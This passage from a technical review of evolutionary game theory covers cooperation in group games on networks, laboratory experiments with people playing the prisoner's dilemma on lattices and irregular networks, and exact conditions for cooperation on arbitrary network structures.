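Triangles lower the threshold here, although they make no difference in the donation game between direct neighbours. With eight neighbours and no triangles, the critical synergy factor would be 7.36 instead of 5.79. Triangles increase the number of groups that two neighbours share, so more of a contributor's help goes to agents who are likely to have the same strategy. Wang and Su find that clustering notably helps cooperation only under the death-birth rule. Under pairwise comparison, agents compete with their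 direct neighbours, so the extra help also goes to their competitors.

The last column follows because pairwise comparison never favours cooperation in a donation game with a positive cost. In the public goods game, the net cost of contributing falls to zero only when r reaches G, so a large regular network has the same threshold as a well-mixed population.

The critical synergy factor is higher in small populations. With 100 agents on the four-neighbour lattice, it is 3.77 under the death-birth rule and 5.21 under pairwise comparison. The second value comes from the formula G(N − 1)/(N − G), which grows without limit as the group size G approaches the population size N. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, explain the extreme case in which everyone belongs to one group. All players then receive the same share, so a defector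 always earns c more than a contributor. Selection therefore favours defectors even when the synergy factor r is above G and each contributor would lose by switching to defection.

### Simulations with stronger selection

These thresholds hold under weak selection. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, simulated the linear game with pairwise comparison over a wide range of noise levels K. They compared games between pairs of neighbours with games in full groups, on lattices up to 1,600 agents wide. To make the two comparable, they divided the synergy factor r by the group size G.

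On the square lattice, cooperators survived at lower values of r/G in groups of five than in pairs, but full cooperation needed a slightly higher r/G. For pairs, cooperators again did best at an intermediate noise level, and the value of r at which they died out returned to G when noise was very low or very high. The weak-selection theory predicts the return at high noise. In groups of five, cooperators did best as the noise approached zero.

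The honeycomb lattice, where each agent has three neighbours, and a random network with four neighbours per agent showed the same contrast. Both have few triangles. On the triangular lattice, low noise was already best for pairwise games, and larger groups did not change this. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that shared groups connect agents who have no direct link, which creates the overlapping triangles that the other networks lack.

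The simulated game is linear, so donation games with all 12 partners would give each agent exactly the same payoff as the group game in every round, at any selection strength. The larger set of partners therefore changes the results. Perc and colleagues take these results as evidence that group interactions are more than a sum of pairwise ones, which is true if the sum includes only direct neighbours.

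In 2008 Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated public goods games on scale-free networks, where a hub takes part in many groups and is at the centre of a large one. They compared two assumptions about contributions. In the first, a cooperator contributes c to every group, so a cooperator with 49 neighbours contributes 50c in total. In the second, every cooperator has a total of c to give and divides it equally among its groups.

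Variation in the number of neighbours promoted cooperation, and did so much more strongly when each cooperator divided a fixed total among its groups. Payoffs are still sums of donations, but the size of each donation now depends on the giver. A cooperator with two neighbours puts c/3 into each of its three groups, while a hub with 49 neighbours puts only c/50 into each of its 50. A cooperating hub surrounded by cooperators therefore receives far more than it gives, and its neighbours tend to copy it. As in the pairwise simulations with hubs, agents add up their payoffs, and a defecting hub earns less as its neighbours copy it.

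### Volunteers and thresholds

In the volunteer's dilemma, every member of the group receives v if at least one member pays a cost c. A defector therefore earns 0 if none of its co-players volunteer and v if one or more do. In a sum of pairwise games, each additional volunteer would add another v, so the volunteer's dilemma can't be reduced to pairwise games in groups larger than two. The multi-player snowdrift game is similar, except that the volunteers split the cost. In a threshold public goods game, contributions produce nothing unless at least M members contribute.

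Such games can have several mixed equilibria, which are proportions of cooperators and defectors at which both strategies earn the same payoff. A large well-mixed population with two strategies can have up to G − 1 of them. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) add in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* that at most about half are stable.

The advantage of cooperating when j co-players cooperate is a(j) − b(j), and the number of times it changes sign as j increases limits the number of equilibria. It never changes sign in the linear game and changes once in the volunteer's dilemma, where a player gains by volunteering only if nobody else does. A well-mixed population therefore settles at the fraction of volunteers x for which (1 − x)^(G − 1), the chance that no co-player volunteers, equals c/v. If v is ten times c, 44% of agents volunteer in groups of five and 11% in groups of 20.

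In a threshold game, the sign can change twice. Take groups of five with r = 4 and c = 1, where the pool pays out only if at least three members contribute. Contributing has these effects on a player's own payoff:

- With no or one other contributor, the threshold is out of reach and the player loses 1.
- With exactly two other contributors, the player's contribution secures a share of 12/5 and yields a net gain of 1.4.
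- With three or four other contributors, it adds only 4/5 to the player's share and so loses 0.2.

The two strategies earn the same when about 41% or 82% of the population contributes. Below 41%, too few groups come close to the threshold, and contributing dies out. If the share of contributors starts above 41% but below 100%, it moves to 82% and stays there. Without the threshold, contributors would always disappear at r = 4, so a rule that rewards groups less often can sustain more cooperation.

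### Structure coefficients for groups

For pairwise games with two strategies, one structure coefficient sums up the effect of the network and the update rule. Bin Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale extended the condition to group games in 2013. Under weak selection, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if

Σⱼ σⱼ[a(j) − b(G − 1 − j)] > 0,

where j runs from 0 to G − 1. The term in brackets is the "gain from flipping". Suppose an agent defects, and then it and all its co-players switch strategies, so that it now cooperates with j cooperators. The gain from flipping is the resulting change in its payoff. There are G coefficients, but only their ratios matter, so a game of G players needs G − 1 numbers. As Wang and colleagues put it for k + 1 players, it takes k coefficients.

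If the coefficients are positive, we can scale them to add up to 1 and treat them as probabilities. The condition is then that the average gain from flipping is positive. In a linear game, the gain is a straight line in j, so its average depends only on a single number, the average of j. In other games, the average gain depends on the whole distribution of j.

Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, worked out the coefficients for regular networks under the death-birth rule. They assumed that an agent plays only in the group it hosts. On a large ring, where groups have three members, cooperation is favoured if

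a(1) + a(2) > b(0) + b(1).

This is the border argument from the donation game, applied to group payoffs. The border cooperator, who earns a(1), competes with an inner defector, who earns b(0), and an inner cooperator, who earns a(2), competes with the border defector, who earns b(1). Cooperation can satisfy the condition even if a defector would always earn more than a cooperator with the same co-players. Peña and colleagues point out that this is impossible in a well-mixed population.

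If every agent on the ring also plays in its neighbours' groups, the weights for j = 0, 1 and 2 change from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Cooperation then generally requires more favourable payoffs. In the linear game, for example, the critical synergy factor rises from 1.5 to 1.8.

For networks with three or more neighbours per agent, Peña and colleagues used pair approximation. The average of j is (k + 1)/2, compared with k/2 in a large well-mixed population. A game with k = 3 shows how the weights work. Groups have four members, and everyone receives v if at least two members pay c.

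| Cooperating co-players, j | Gain from flipping | Weight, well-mixed | Weight, network with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −v − c | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −c | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 2 | v − c | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 3 | v − c | 0.25 | 0.31 |

In the well-mixed population, the average gain is v/4 − c, so v must exceed 4c. On the network, it is about 0.69v − c, so v must exceed only 1.45c. Most of the improvement comes from the first row, which compares a lone cooperator, who loses c and gains nothing, with a lone defector among cooperators, who gets v without losing c. This comparison has very little weight on the network.

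The network helps much less in the volunteer's dilemma. When one volunteer is enough, the gain from flipping is v − c for j = 3 and −c otherwise, so only the weight in the last row counts. The condition on the network is then v > 3.2c. It is v > 1.45c again with a threshold of three, and v > 3.2c if all four members must contribute. In the well-mixed population, the condition is v > 4c whatever the threshold. How much the network helps therefore depends on how many contributors a group needs.

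Contributors may also have different tasks. Su, Zhou and Wang (2018), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity*, use the example of army ants carrying prey together. They model two fixed tasks, and the group benefits only if at least one member cooperates in each. Compared with a game where any two cooperators were enough, cooperation needed a much lower benefit-to-cost ratio when only one of an agent's neighbours shared its task, and a far higher one when nearly all of them did.

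### Networks that make cooperation harder

For k from 3 to 100, Peña and colleagues checked numerically that the network puts more weight on high values of j than a well-mixed population does. If their approximation holds, a network helps cooperation in every game where payoffs do not fall as the number of cooperating co-players rises. This result may not hold more generally.

One is that it concerns the contest between a lone cooperator and a lone defector, and a population may start from some other mixture. Li and colleagues studied a threshold game in which everyone must contribute. Each member then gets rc − c, while in any other group contributors lose c and defectors get nothing. In a large well-mixed population, contributors increase if rxᵏ > 1, where k is the number of co-players and xᵏ the chance that all of them contribute. On a regular network under the death-birth rule, with every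 agent hosting a group, the condition of Li and colleagues is equivalent to

rpᵏ > k/(k − 1),

where p is the chance that a neighbour of a contributor also contributes.

Clustering helps contributors by making p larger than x. But a contributor who competes with a defector shares at least one group with that defector, or with the defector whose place is vacant, and that group always fails. The right-hand side is therefore larger than 1.

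In groups of six, where k = 5, the outcome depends on r as follows:

| Synergy factor r | Contributors needed to take over, well-mixed | Contributors needed, network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 98% | impossible |
| 2.3 | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 63% | 55% |
| 2,000 | 22% | none beyond a small initial number |

At low r, the network can thus eliminate cooperation that would survive in a well-mixed population that started with enough contributors. At high r, the network reduces the number of initial contributors needed for cooperation to survive. Contributors can increase from very low numbers on the network only when r is above 1,280, and they can never do so in a large well-mixed population.

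The other reason is that pair approximation ignores triangles. Peña and colleagues simulated the volunteer's dilemma with 100 agents at selection strength w = 0.01, using ten million runs for each fixation probability. The results agreed well with the theory on random regular networks, but on lattices and on rings where agents have four or more neighbours, cooperation needed a higher v/c than predicted. With six or more neighbours, it needed a higher v/c than in a well-mixed population.

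The approximation puts the critical v/c at 6.72 for six neighbours and 8.82 for eight, compared with 7 and 9 in a large well-mixed population, so even a small error could erase the predicted difference. It also misses an advantage that defectors have in networks with many triangles. Two agents competing for a vacant place in such a network are often neighbours, so a defector competing with a volunteer often has that volunteer in its own group and gets v without volunteering.

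Another form of weak selection compares two strategies that cooperate with almost the same probability, instead of comparing agents who always cooperate with agents who never do. The payoff difference between the strategies is then nearly linear, so the single coefficient from pairwise games is enough for groups of any size. Peña and colleagues note that this approach also predicts that the network helps, contrary to their simulations on lattices. In linear games, the death-birth rule gives these lattices a lower threshold than a well-mixed population of the same size. The lattices' harmful effect here therefore depends on a second volunteer adding nothing.

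## Experiments with people on networks

The theory assumes that agents copy neighbours who earn more, and predicts that the network then affects how much they cooperate. Researchers have tested both ideas by paying volunteers to play a prisoner's dilemma on virtual networks. In each round of a typical experiment, each player chooses one action to use against all neighbours, then sees what those neighbours did and earned.

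### How people change strategy

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the update rule people use. They put 400 German students into groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 lattice whose opposite edges join, so that everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each, while a defector earned €0.40 against a cooperator, who got nothing. This is a donation game with b/c = 3 and €0.10 added to every payoff. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds, and in the other 10 a computer moved everyone to a random place before each round.

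Cooperation started at about 70% in both kinds of group and then declined, with no significant difference between them. Stable clusters of cooperators did not form.

In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62% of the early decisions agreed with the imitate-the-best rule. This is a weak result, because a player who chooses randomly between two actions agrees with the rule half the time. If the 38% that disagreed came from random choices, about 76% of all early decisions were random. By the last round, the share of random decisions had fallen to about 30%.

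Traulsen and colleagues also fitted a version of pairwise comparison, in which a player looks at the best-paid neighbour who used the other strategy. The fitted selection strength was β = 1.2 with payoffs in euros, which may be too strong for the weak-selection formulas to apply. At this strength, a player switches with a probability of 77% if that neighbour earned one euro more, and 50% if both earned the same. Separate curves for the two strategies fitted better. At equal payoffs, cooperators switched about 53% of the time and defectors about 31%.

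Players often switched strategies even when all their neighbours used the same strategy as they did. Defectors with four defecting neighbours switched to cooperation 25% of the time, and cooperators with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection 28% of the time, although the second figure comes from only 45 cases. Most models leave out this spontaneous switching or make it very rare. At a rate of 28%, four cooperators surrounded by cooperators have only about a 27% chance of all cooperating again in the next round, so cooperative clusters break up from the inside.

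In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed these data and found even less evidence of copying. About 75% of decisions matched the last move of the best-paid neighbour, but that neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be copying. When the researchers randomly reassigned the recorded players to other positions on the lattice, the number of matches fell only slightly, though the difference was statistically significant.

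Players changed their strategies in the same way whether or not their neighbours were fixed. The researchers then simulated the fitted rules on larger lattices, and spatial structure again made no difference. Spatial structure raised cooperation only when they used the imitate-the-best rule and removed all random choices.

### A lattice and a network with hubs

Groups of 16 may be too small for clusters to form. For *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) therefore recruited 1,229 final-year students from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain, to play at the same time. The computer placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a mixed network, where most players had few neighbours but some had as many as 16.

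Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. The instructions named the two actions after colours and never mentioned a prisoner's dilemma. Players kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds, then played 59 control rounds in which they moved to a new random place every time.

With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% on both networks, and then slowly to around 30%. In the control rounds it was low from the start. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who repeated the experiment with language models, give the average share of rounds in which each person cooperated:

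| Network | Fixed neighbours | Reshuffled neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, four neighbours each | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Mixed network, 2 to 16 neighbours | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Cooperation rates on the two networks differ by only three or four percentage points. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the small gap with fixed neighbours to a difference in the first rounds, and found that the spread of individual cooperation rates was statistically indistinguishable between the networks.

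Fixed neighbours seem to raise cooperation by about eight percentage points, but the control always came second, after the same players had learned to expect defection. An earlier experiment with 169 people, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), helps separate the two effects. It used the same payoffs on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours per player, and added a second part with fixed neighbours after the control. Cooperation was about 20% throughout the control, rose to 32% when neighbours became fixed again, then fell back to roughly the control level. People apparently try to build cooperation when they know they will meet the same neighbours again, but they do not sustain it.

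These results count against the prediction that hubs promote cooperation. In the simulations of scale-free networks, cooperation stayed high over a range of temptations that includes the one used in these experiments (10/7, or about 1.43, in Nowak and May's notation). The lattice result is less surprising, because simulated cooperators on a four-neighbour lattice also die out at this temptation if copying is noisy.

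However, the experiment was not an exact test of the hub mechanism, which depends on the large total payoffs of hubs. Each student saw neighbours' earnings rescaled to the student's own number of neighbours, so the student could not work out how many links a neighbour had. A defecting hub that earned 160 points from 16 cooperators would have appeared to a player with four neighbours to have earned 40. The mixed network also had very few hubs. Players with many neighbours did not cooperate noticeably more or less than others, but the estimates for them are imprecise. The experiment therefore shows that an uneven network does not by itself make people more cooperative, but it does not show what would happen if everyone could see how much the hubs earn.

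### Responding to actions instead of payoffs

In the 2010 experiment, Grujić and colleagues looked for the rule that players used to choose their moves. More than 70% of moves matched the best-paid neighbour's, but this was no more than chance would produce, and in a questionnaire afterwards nobody mentioned copying the most successful neighbour. The player's own last move and the number of cooperating neighbours together explained much more. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when their neighbours did, and sometimes less likely. Grujić and colleagues called this behaviour "moody conditional cooperation".

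It described 125 of the 169 players in the first part of the experiment and 91 in the last. The number who always or mostly defected rose from 41 to 69, and only a handful nearly always cooperated.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks, whereas the largest payoff difference in a player's neighbourhood did not help to predict the next move. The lines they fitted to the lattice data give these chances of cooperating:

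| Player's last move | If no neighbour cooperated | If all neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Defected | 35% | 20% |

These numbers are enough to explain why the network had so little effect. Let x be the fraction of players who cooperate, and suppose that the same fraction of each player's neighbours cooperate. The level of cooperation is steady if

x = x(0.457 + 0.122x) + (1 − x)(0.350 − 0.149x),

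which gives x = 0.37, the average that the players on the lattice actually reached. The number of neighbours does not appear in the equation, because people respond to the fraction who cooperate.

Clustering also has little effect. If the share of cooperators among neighbours were 10 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors, x would rise by less than one percentage point. A defector beside a cluster of cooperators becomes, if anything, more likely to keep defecting, unlike under the copying rules.

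*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted this result. Its simulations mixed cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators in fixed proportions, and cooperation reached the same level in a well-mixed population and on very different networks. The model does not reproduce the slow decline in cooperation that followed the first quick drop. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute this decline to conditional cooperators who gave up and became defectors.

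Other models can fit the same averages. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the data from both networks using a model in which players weigh their own gain against conforming to those around them. Matching the overall level of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that a model describes how people decide.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested more directly whether payoffs matter by hiding neighbours' earnings from some players. In Brussels, 144 people played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. Five groups saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, and four saw only the moves. Average cooperation was similar in both conditions, at 30–40% after the first rounds.

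Players did respond more to their neighbours' earnings when they could see them. For each extra point by which a neighbour was ahead, the odds that a player changed strategy rose by about 3% when earnings were hidden and 7% when they were visible. This need not help cooperation, because the neighbours who earn most are usually defectors. Moody conditional cooperation appeared in both versions, and Grujić and Lenaerts note that it is hard to tell apart from copying in the data. They also point out that a large payoff gap might provoke an emotional reaction that looks like imitation.

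*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (2021) proposes further experiments that vary what players can see, and it treats which update rules people use as an open question.

### Stable cooperation on small rings

Rand, Nowak and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). They argued that most earlier experiments had used games in which b/c was below the number of neighbours k, where the theory does not predict cooperation. They therefore chose games on both sides of this threshold.

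In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each player had two neighbours on a ring, and b/c was 6. Cooperation stayed high when the neighbours were fixed and declined when they changed every round.

In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. The nine treatments combined two, four or six neighbours (k) with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, 4 or 6. In the three treatments where b/c exceeded k, cooperation stopped falling after the first half of the game. In the other six it kept falling, even where b/c equalled k. Cooperation also declined when the researchers reshuffled players' neighbours in the three treatments where b/c exceeded k.

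Cooperators formed clusters, as the theory predicts. Above the threshold, they had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. A high b/c makes cooperation more attractive on any network, so Rand and colleagues controlled for it. The difference between the two sides of the threshold remained, though in the final round it was only just significant (P = 0.047).

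Gracia-Lázaro's payoffs do not form a donation game, but Rand and colleagues use the structure coefficient to convert them into an equivalent ratio that can be compared with the other experiments. When S and P are zero, this ratio is (T + R)/(T − R), here 17/3, or about 5.7. The thresholds in the table come from the death-birth formula for finite populations, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), and can be well above k in small groups.

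| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Threshold | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | declined |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | declined |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | declined |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | about 8 | 2 | 6 | about 3 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | stable |
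| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | stable |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | declined |

Grujić and Lenaerts observed low cooperation, as the theory predicts for a group of 16, where the b/c threshold is 7. They had chosen b/c = 5 to satisfy the rule, but 5 exceeds only the large-population threshold of 4, and they concluded from their result that the rule may need revision. The Spanish lattice is the only clear conflict in the table.

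Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro's team ran each network only once, and that high-school students may experiment more than older players. In the online experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated defected 5% of the time above the threshold and 14% at or below it. The fitted line for the Spanish lattice implies 42%. This spontaneous switching raises the ratio that cooperation needs. Rand and colleagues calculate that with four neighbours, a rate of 5% already raises it to about 5, so at the Spanish rate a ratio of 5.7 would probably be far too low. This doesn't settle the matter, because people may experiment less when cooperation is going well.

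The experiments also differed in length and presentation. On the Spanish lattice, cooperation fell from about 40% to 30% over about 40 rounds. At that rate, cooperation would fall only about two percentage points over the last seven rounds of the online experiment, which would be hard to detect. Cooperation stayed stable in only one long run, at Yale, where each player had two neighbours and could easily reward or punish them by cooperating or defecting. The evidence for stable cooperation with four neighbours therefore comes only from 15-round games.

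In Rand's experiments, cooperators paid 10 points per neighbour and could lose money in a round. In the Spanish game, nobody could lose points, and players earned nothing against a defector whether they cooperated or defected. The Spanish players had 20 seconds per move, after which a computer chose for them, usually by repeating their last move. The computer made about 10% of all choices.

Even where b/c > k predicts the outcome, people may not be following the process behind it. The threshold comes from the death-birth rule, whereas the rule that Traulsen and colleagues fitted is closer to pairwise comparison, which has no such threshold. Rand and colleagues suggest another reason why people might respond to the threshold. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − ck, which is positive exactly when b/c > k. Above the threshold, people who keep cooperating as long as they do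 not lose by it would therefore need only one cooperating neighbour. This does not explain the Spanish result, where many cooperators stopped cooperating even though they never lost anything.

All these experiments fixed the links or changed them at random. People may cooperate more if they can choose their partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often, but not when they could change them only rarely. Players who could change links often kept cooperation high by dropping defectors and linking to cooperators.

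### Which update rules produce this behaviour

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, studied what kind of learning would lead people to respond to their neighbours' actions and their own last move. They simulated agents who all behave as moody conditional cooperators but differ in how strongly they react. Each agent has three parameters, q, p and r. It cooperates with probability q after defecting and with probability px + r after cooperating, where x is now the fraction of its neighbours who cooperated.

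The agents then revised these three numbers using one of seven update rules, in a well-mixed population, on lattices and on scale-free networks. A successful rule had to produce values like those measured in people and the same level of cooperation on every network.

| Update rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Proportional imitation, pairwise comparison, death-birth, imitate the best | cooperation usually depends on the network and often disappears; the surviving numbers differ from run to run |
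| Copying a random neighbour regardless of payoff | cooperation stays near its starting level; the surviving numbers are a matter of chance |
| Best response to the neighbours' last moves | everyone defects on every network |
| Reinforcement learning | about 30% cooperation on every network; the numbers settle near those measured in people |

Under reinforcement learning, agents compare their payoff with an aspiration level, a payoff that would satisfy them. They become more likely to repeat an action that reached this level and less likely to repeat one that fell short. They ignore their neighbours' payoffs, which is why the network has so little influence.

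The result depends to some extent on the aspiration level. Cimini and Sánchez obtained 30% cooperation when this level was between the payoffs for mutual defection (P) and mutual cooperation (R). If agents aspired to more than R, cooperation rose to about 50%, because neither outcome satisfied them and they kept alternating. If they aspired to less than P, the network mattered again. When the aspiration level adjusted to recent payoffs, it stayed between P and R by itself, and cooperation was about 20%. Adding permanent defectors, as in the real experiments, lowered cooperation but left the learners' three numbers unchanged.

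Every agent was a moody conditional cooperator from the start, so the test shows which rules sustain this behaviour at realistic values, but not how it arises. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016) attributes the behaviour to learning with an aspiration level, and its results also hardly depended on population structure.

Learning from one's own payoffs is also plausible because, as *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) points out, a strategy that works for one player may not work for another who faces different partners. On a network, no two neighbours have exactly the same partners. But people who learned only from their own payoffs would behave the same whether or not they could see what others earned. The players in Brussels behaved differently when they could see this, so reinforcement learning can be only part of the explanation.

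## Conditions for cooperation on any network

The rule b/c > k assumes that every agent has the same number of neighbours, so it gives no threshold for a network like the one in the Spanish experiment, where some students had two neighbours and others had 16. Theorists had studied such networks only through simulations, approximations and a few special cases. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) then derived an exact condition for pairwise games under weak selection.

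### Meeting times for every pair of agents

The derivation again traces strategies back in time as random walks. On an irregular network, the coalescence time depends on which two agents the walks start from, so every pair needs its own equation. Suppose that one of the two walks, chosen at random, takes a step at each moment. The expected meeting time of walks from agents i and j is then

τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½ Σₖ pᵢₖτₖⱼ + ½ Σₖ pⱼₖτᵢₖ,

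where pᵢₖ is the chance that a step from i leads to k, and τᵢᵢ = 0. A network of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs and therefore 4,950 equations. They are all linear, so a computer can solve them exactly.

The solution gives tₙ, the average meeting time of the agents at the two ends of an n-step walk. The walk starts at a random agent, chosen with probability proportional to its number of neighbours. This weighting reflects each position's influence under the death-birth rule. Well-connected agents compete for more vacant places, so their strategies spread further even under neutral drift, when payoffs have no effect. In a star with one hub linked to nine leaves that have no other links, a new strategy has a 1/2 chance of taking over if it starts at the hub, but only a 1/18 chance if it starts at a particular leaf. The birth-death rule reverses the advantage, because the offspring of all nine leaves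 keep replacing the hub. The chances are then 1/82 for the hub and 9/82 for each leaf.

As on regular networks, selection under the death-birth rule favours cooperation if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. If t₃ is greater than t₁, this means

b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

If t₃ is smaller than t₁, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation, and selection can instead favour spite, which means harming one's neighbours at a loss to oneself. These formulas assume that agents average their payoffs over their neighbours. Allen and colleagues tested the threshold on several kinds of irregular network with 100 agents, in batches of half a million simulation runs. It remained accurate when cooperation lowered fitness by 2.5%, about the reduction biologists have measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

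### One star and two stars

A star has only two kinds of pair, so we can solve its equations by hand. With nine leaves, they are

τ(hub, leaf) = 1 + ½ × 8/9 × τ(leaf, leaf) and τ(leaf, leaf) = 1 + τ(hub, leaf).

In the first equation, the walks meet at once if the leaf's walk moves, because it can only go to the hub. If the hub's walk moves, it misses the other walk eight times out of nine. The solution is 2.6 for a hub and a leaf, and 3.6 for two leaves.

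A walk of one or three steps leads from the hub to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub, so t₁ and t₃ are both 2.6. A two-step walk from the hub returns to the hub, while one from a leaf ends at a different leaf eight times out of nine, which gives t₂ = 1.6. The condition for cooperation is therefore 0 × b > 1.6c, which no benefit can satisfy. The same is true for any number of leaves.

When a leaf dies, the hub fills its place whatever the hub has earned. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it. The hub was their only neighbour, so they all received the same help, and a cooperating leaf always earns c less than a defecting leaf.

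Now join two stars by a link between their hubs. If each star has a large number n of leaves, a hub and one of its own leaves meet after about 5 steps, two leaves of the same star after about 6, and two agents in different stars only after about 2n. A random step crosses the link between the hubs about once in 2n steps. Each step in a walk therefore adds about 2n × 1/(2n) = 1 to the average meeting time of its two ends:

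- t₁ = 5 + 1 = 6
- t₂ = 3 + 2 = 5, where the 3 is the average of 0 for walks that start at a hub and 6 for walks that start at a leaf
- t₃ = 5 + 3 = 8

The threshold is 5/(8 − 6) = 2.5. With only ten leaves per star, it is 2.67.

Cooperation can now succeed because the stars compete with each other. The leaves of a star mostly have the same strategy as their hub, so one star may consist of cooperators and the other of defectors. If the defecting hub dies, its leaves have earned nothing, while the neighboring cooperating hub has earned nearly b − c. If the cooperating hub dies, its leaves have earned b − c, while the defecting hub has earned almost nothing. In both cases the cooperators have the advantage when b > c. The threshold for b/c is higher than 1 because cooperating leaves still lose to defecting leaves within a mixed star.

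Cooperation still fails on a single star when payoffs are added up instead of averaged, because each leaf has only one neighbour. On the joined stars, the threshold with added payoffs approaches 1 as the number of leaves grows. The hubs' payoffs are then so much larger than the leaves' that only competition between the stars matters. This fits the earlier simulations, in which hubs helped cooperation mainly when agents added up their payoffs.

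Other small changes to a star make cooperation possible. For stars with many leaves, linking a leaf of one star to the hub of another gives a threshold of 3, and linking a leaf of one to a leaf of the other gives 2.8. Linking the leaves of a single star in pairs, to form a shape like a ceiling fan, gives a threshold of 8. If many stars have all their hubs linked to one another, the threshold falls to 1.5, although the average agent has two neighbours.

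### Thresholds on larger networks

To see how typical these cases are, Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents, generated by ten methods. Cooperation could succeed on 71% of them. The threshold tended to rise with the average number of neighbours, until cooperation became impossible. Wherever cooperation could succeed, b/c had to exceed that average. On a large regular network, b/c only has to reach the average, so with averaged payoffs and weak selection, unequal numbers of neighbours usually make cooperation harder. The cluster of many stars with linked hubs is an exception.

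The threshold depends on more than how many neighbours each agent has. Some networks of six agents have the same neighbour counts, such as 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, but different thresholds. In small networks, cooperation often cannot succeed at all. It can succeed on only one of the six possible networks of four agents, and on 400 of the 853 networks of seven.

Two large social networks came fairly close to the regular rule. In the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts, 5,253 people had an average of 6.5 ties to family, friends and co-workers, and the threshold was 7.96. A Facebook network of 4,039 people with an average of 43.7 ties had a threshold of 48.5. If all ties counted equally, a favour between Facebook friends would have to be worth almost 50 times its cost.

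### Public goods games

In a donation game on a star, every leaf depends on the same hub. If each agent also hosts a group, part of what a leaf contributes to its own group comes back to it. Wang and Su worked out the consequences of this for linear public goods games on any network.

Under weak selection, one can keep the meeting times from neutral drift and replace only the payoffs. Let xᵢ be 1 if agent i contributes and 0 if it does not. Averaged over all its groups, the agent's payoff is rsᵢ − cxᵢ, where sᵢ is the share it would receive if r were 1. The critical synergy factor is

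r* = average of c(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ),

taken over pairs of competitors i and j. These are direct neighbours under pairwise comparison and agents two steps apart under the death-birth rule. The numerator measures how much more contributors pay than their competitors, and the denominator how much more they receive for each unit of r.

Because the game is linear, both averages involve only two agents' strategies at a time, so the meeting times of pairs are enough. Wang and colleagues point out in their review that more complex games may also require meeting times for triples of agents. A population of 100 has 161,700 triples.

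On a star, the critical synergy factor under the death-birth rule is exactly 4, whatever the number of leaves. As before, only competition between leaves matters. In the hub's group, all leaves receive the same share, so a contributing leaf earns c less than a defecting leaf. In its own group of two, it contributes c and gets rc/2 back. Its advantage over a defecting leaf is therefore rc/2 − 2c, which is positive if r is above 4. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold also approaches 4 as the number of leaves grows.

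Wang and Su then varied one feature at a time in random networks of 100 agents. More links per agent raised the threshold, as in the donation game. Triangles noticeably helped cooperation only under the death-birth rule, as on regular networks. In an extreme example, linking a star's leaves in pairs to form a ceiling fan lowers the threshold from 4 to 3.38 under the death-birth rule but raises it from 4 to 5.25 under pairwise comparison.

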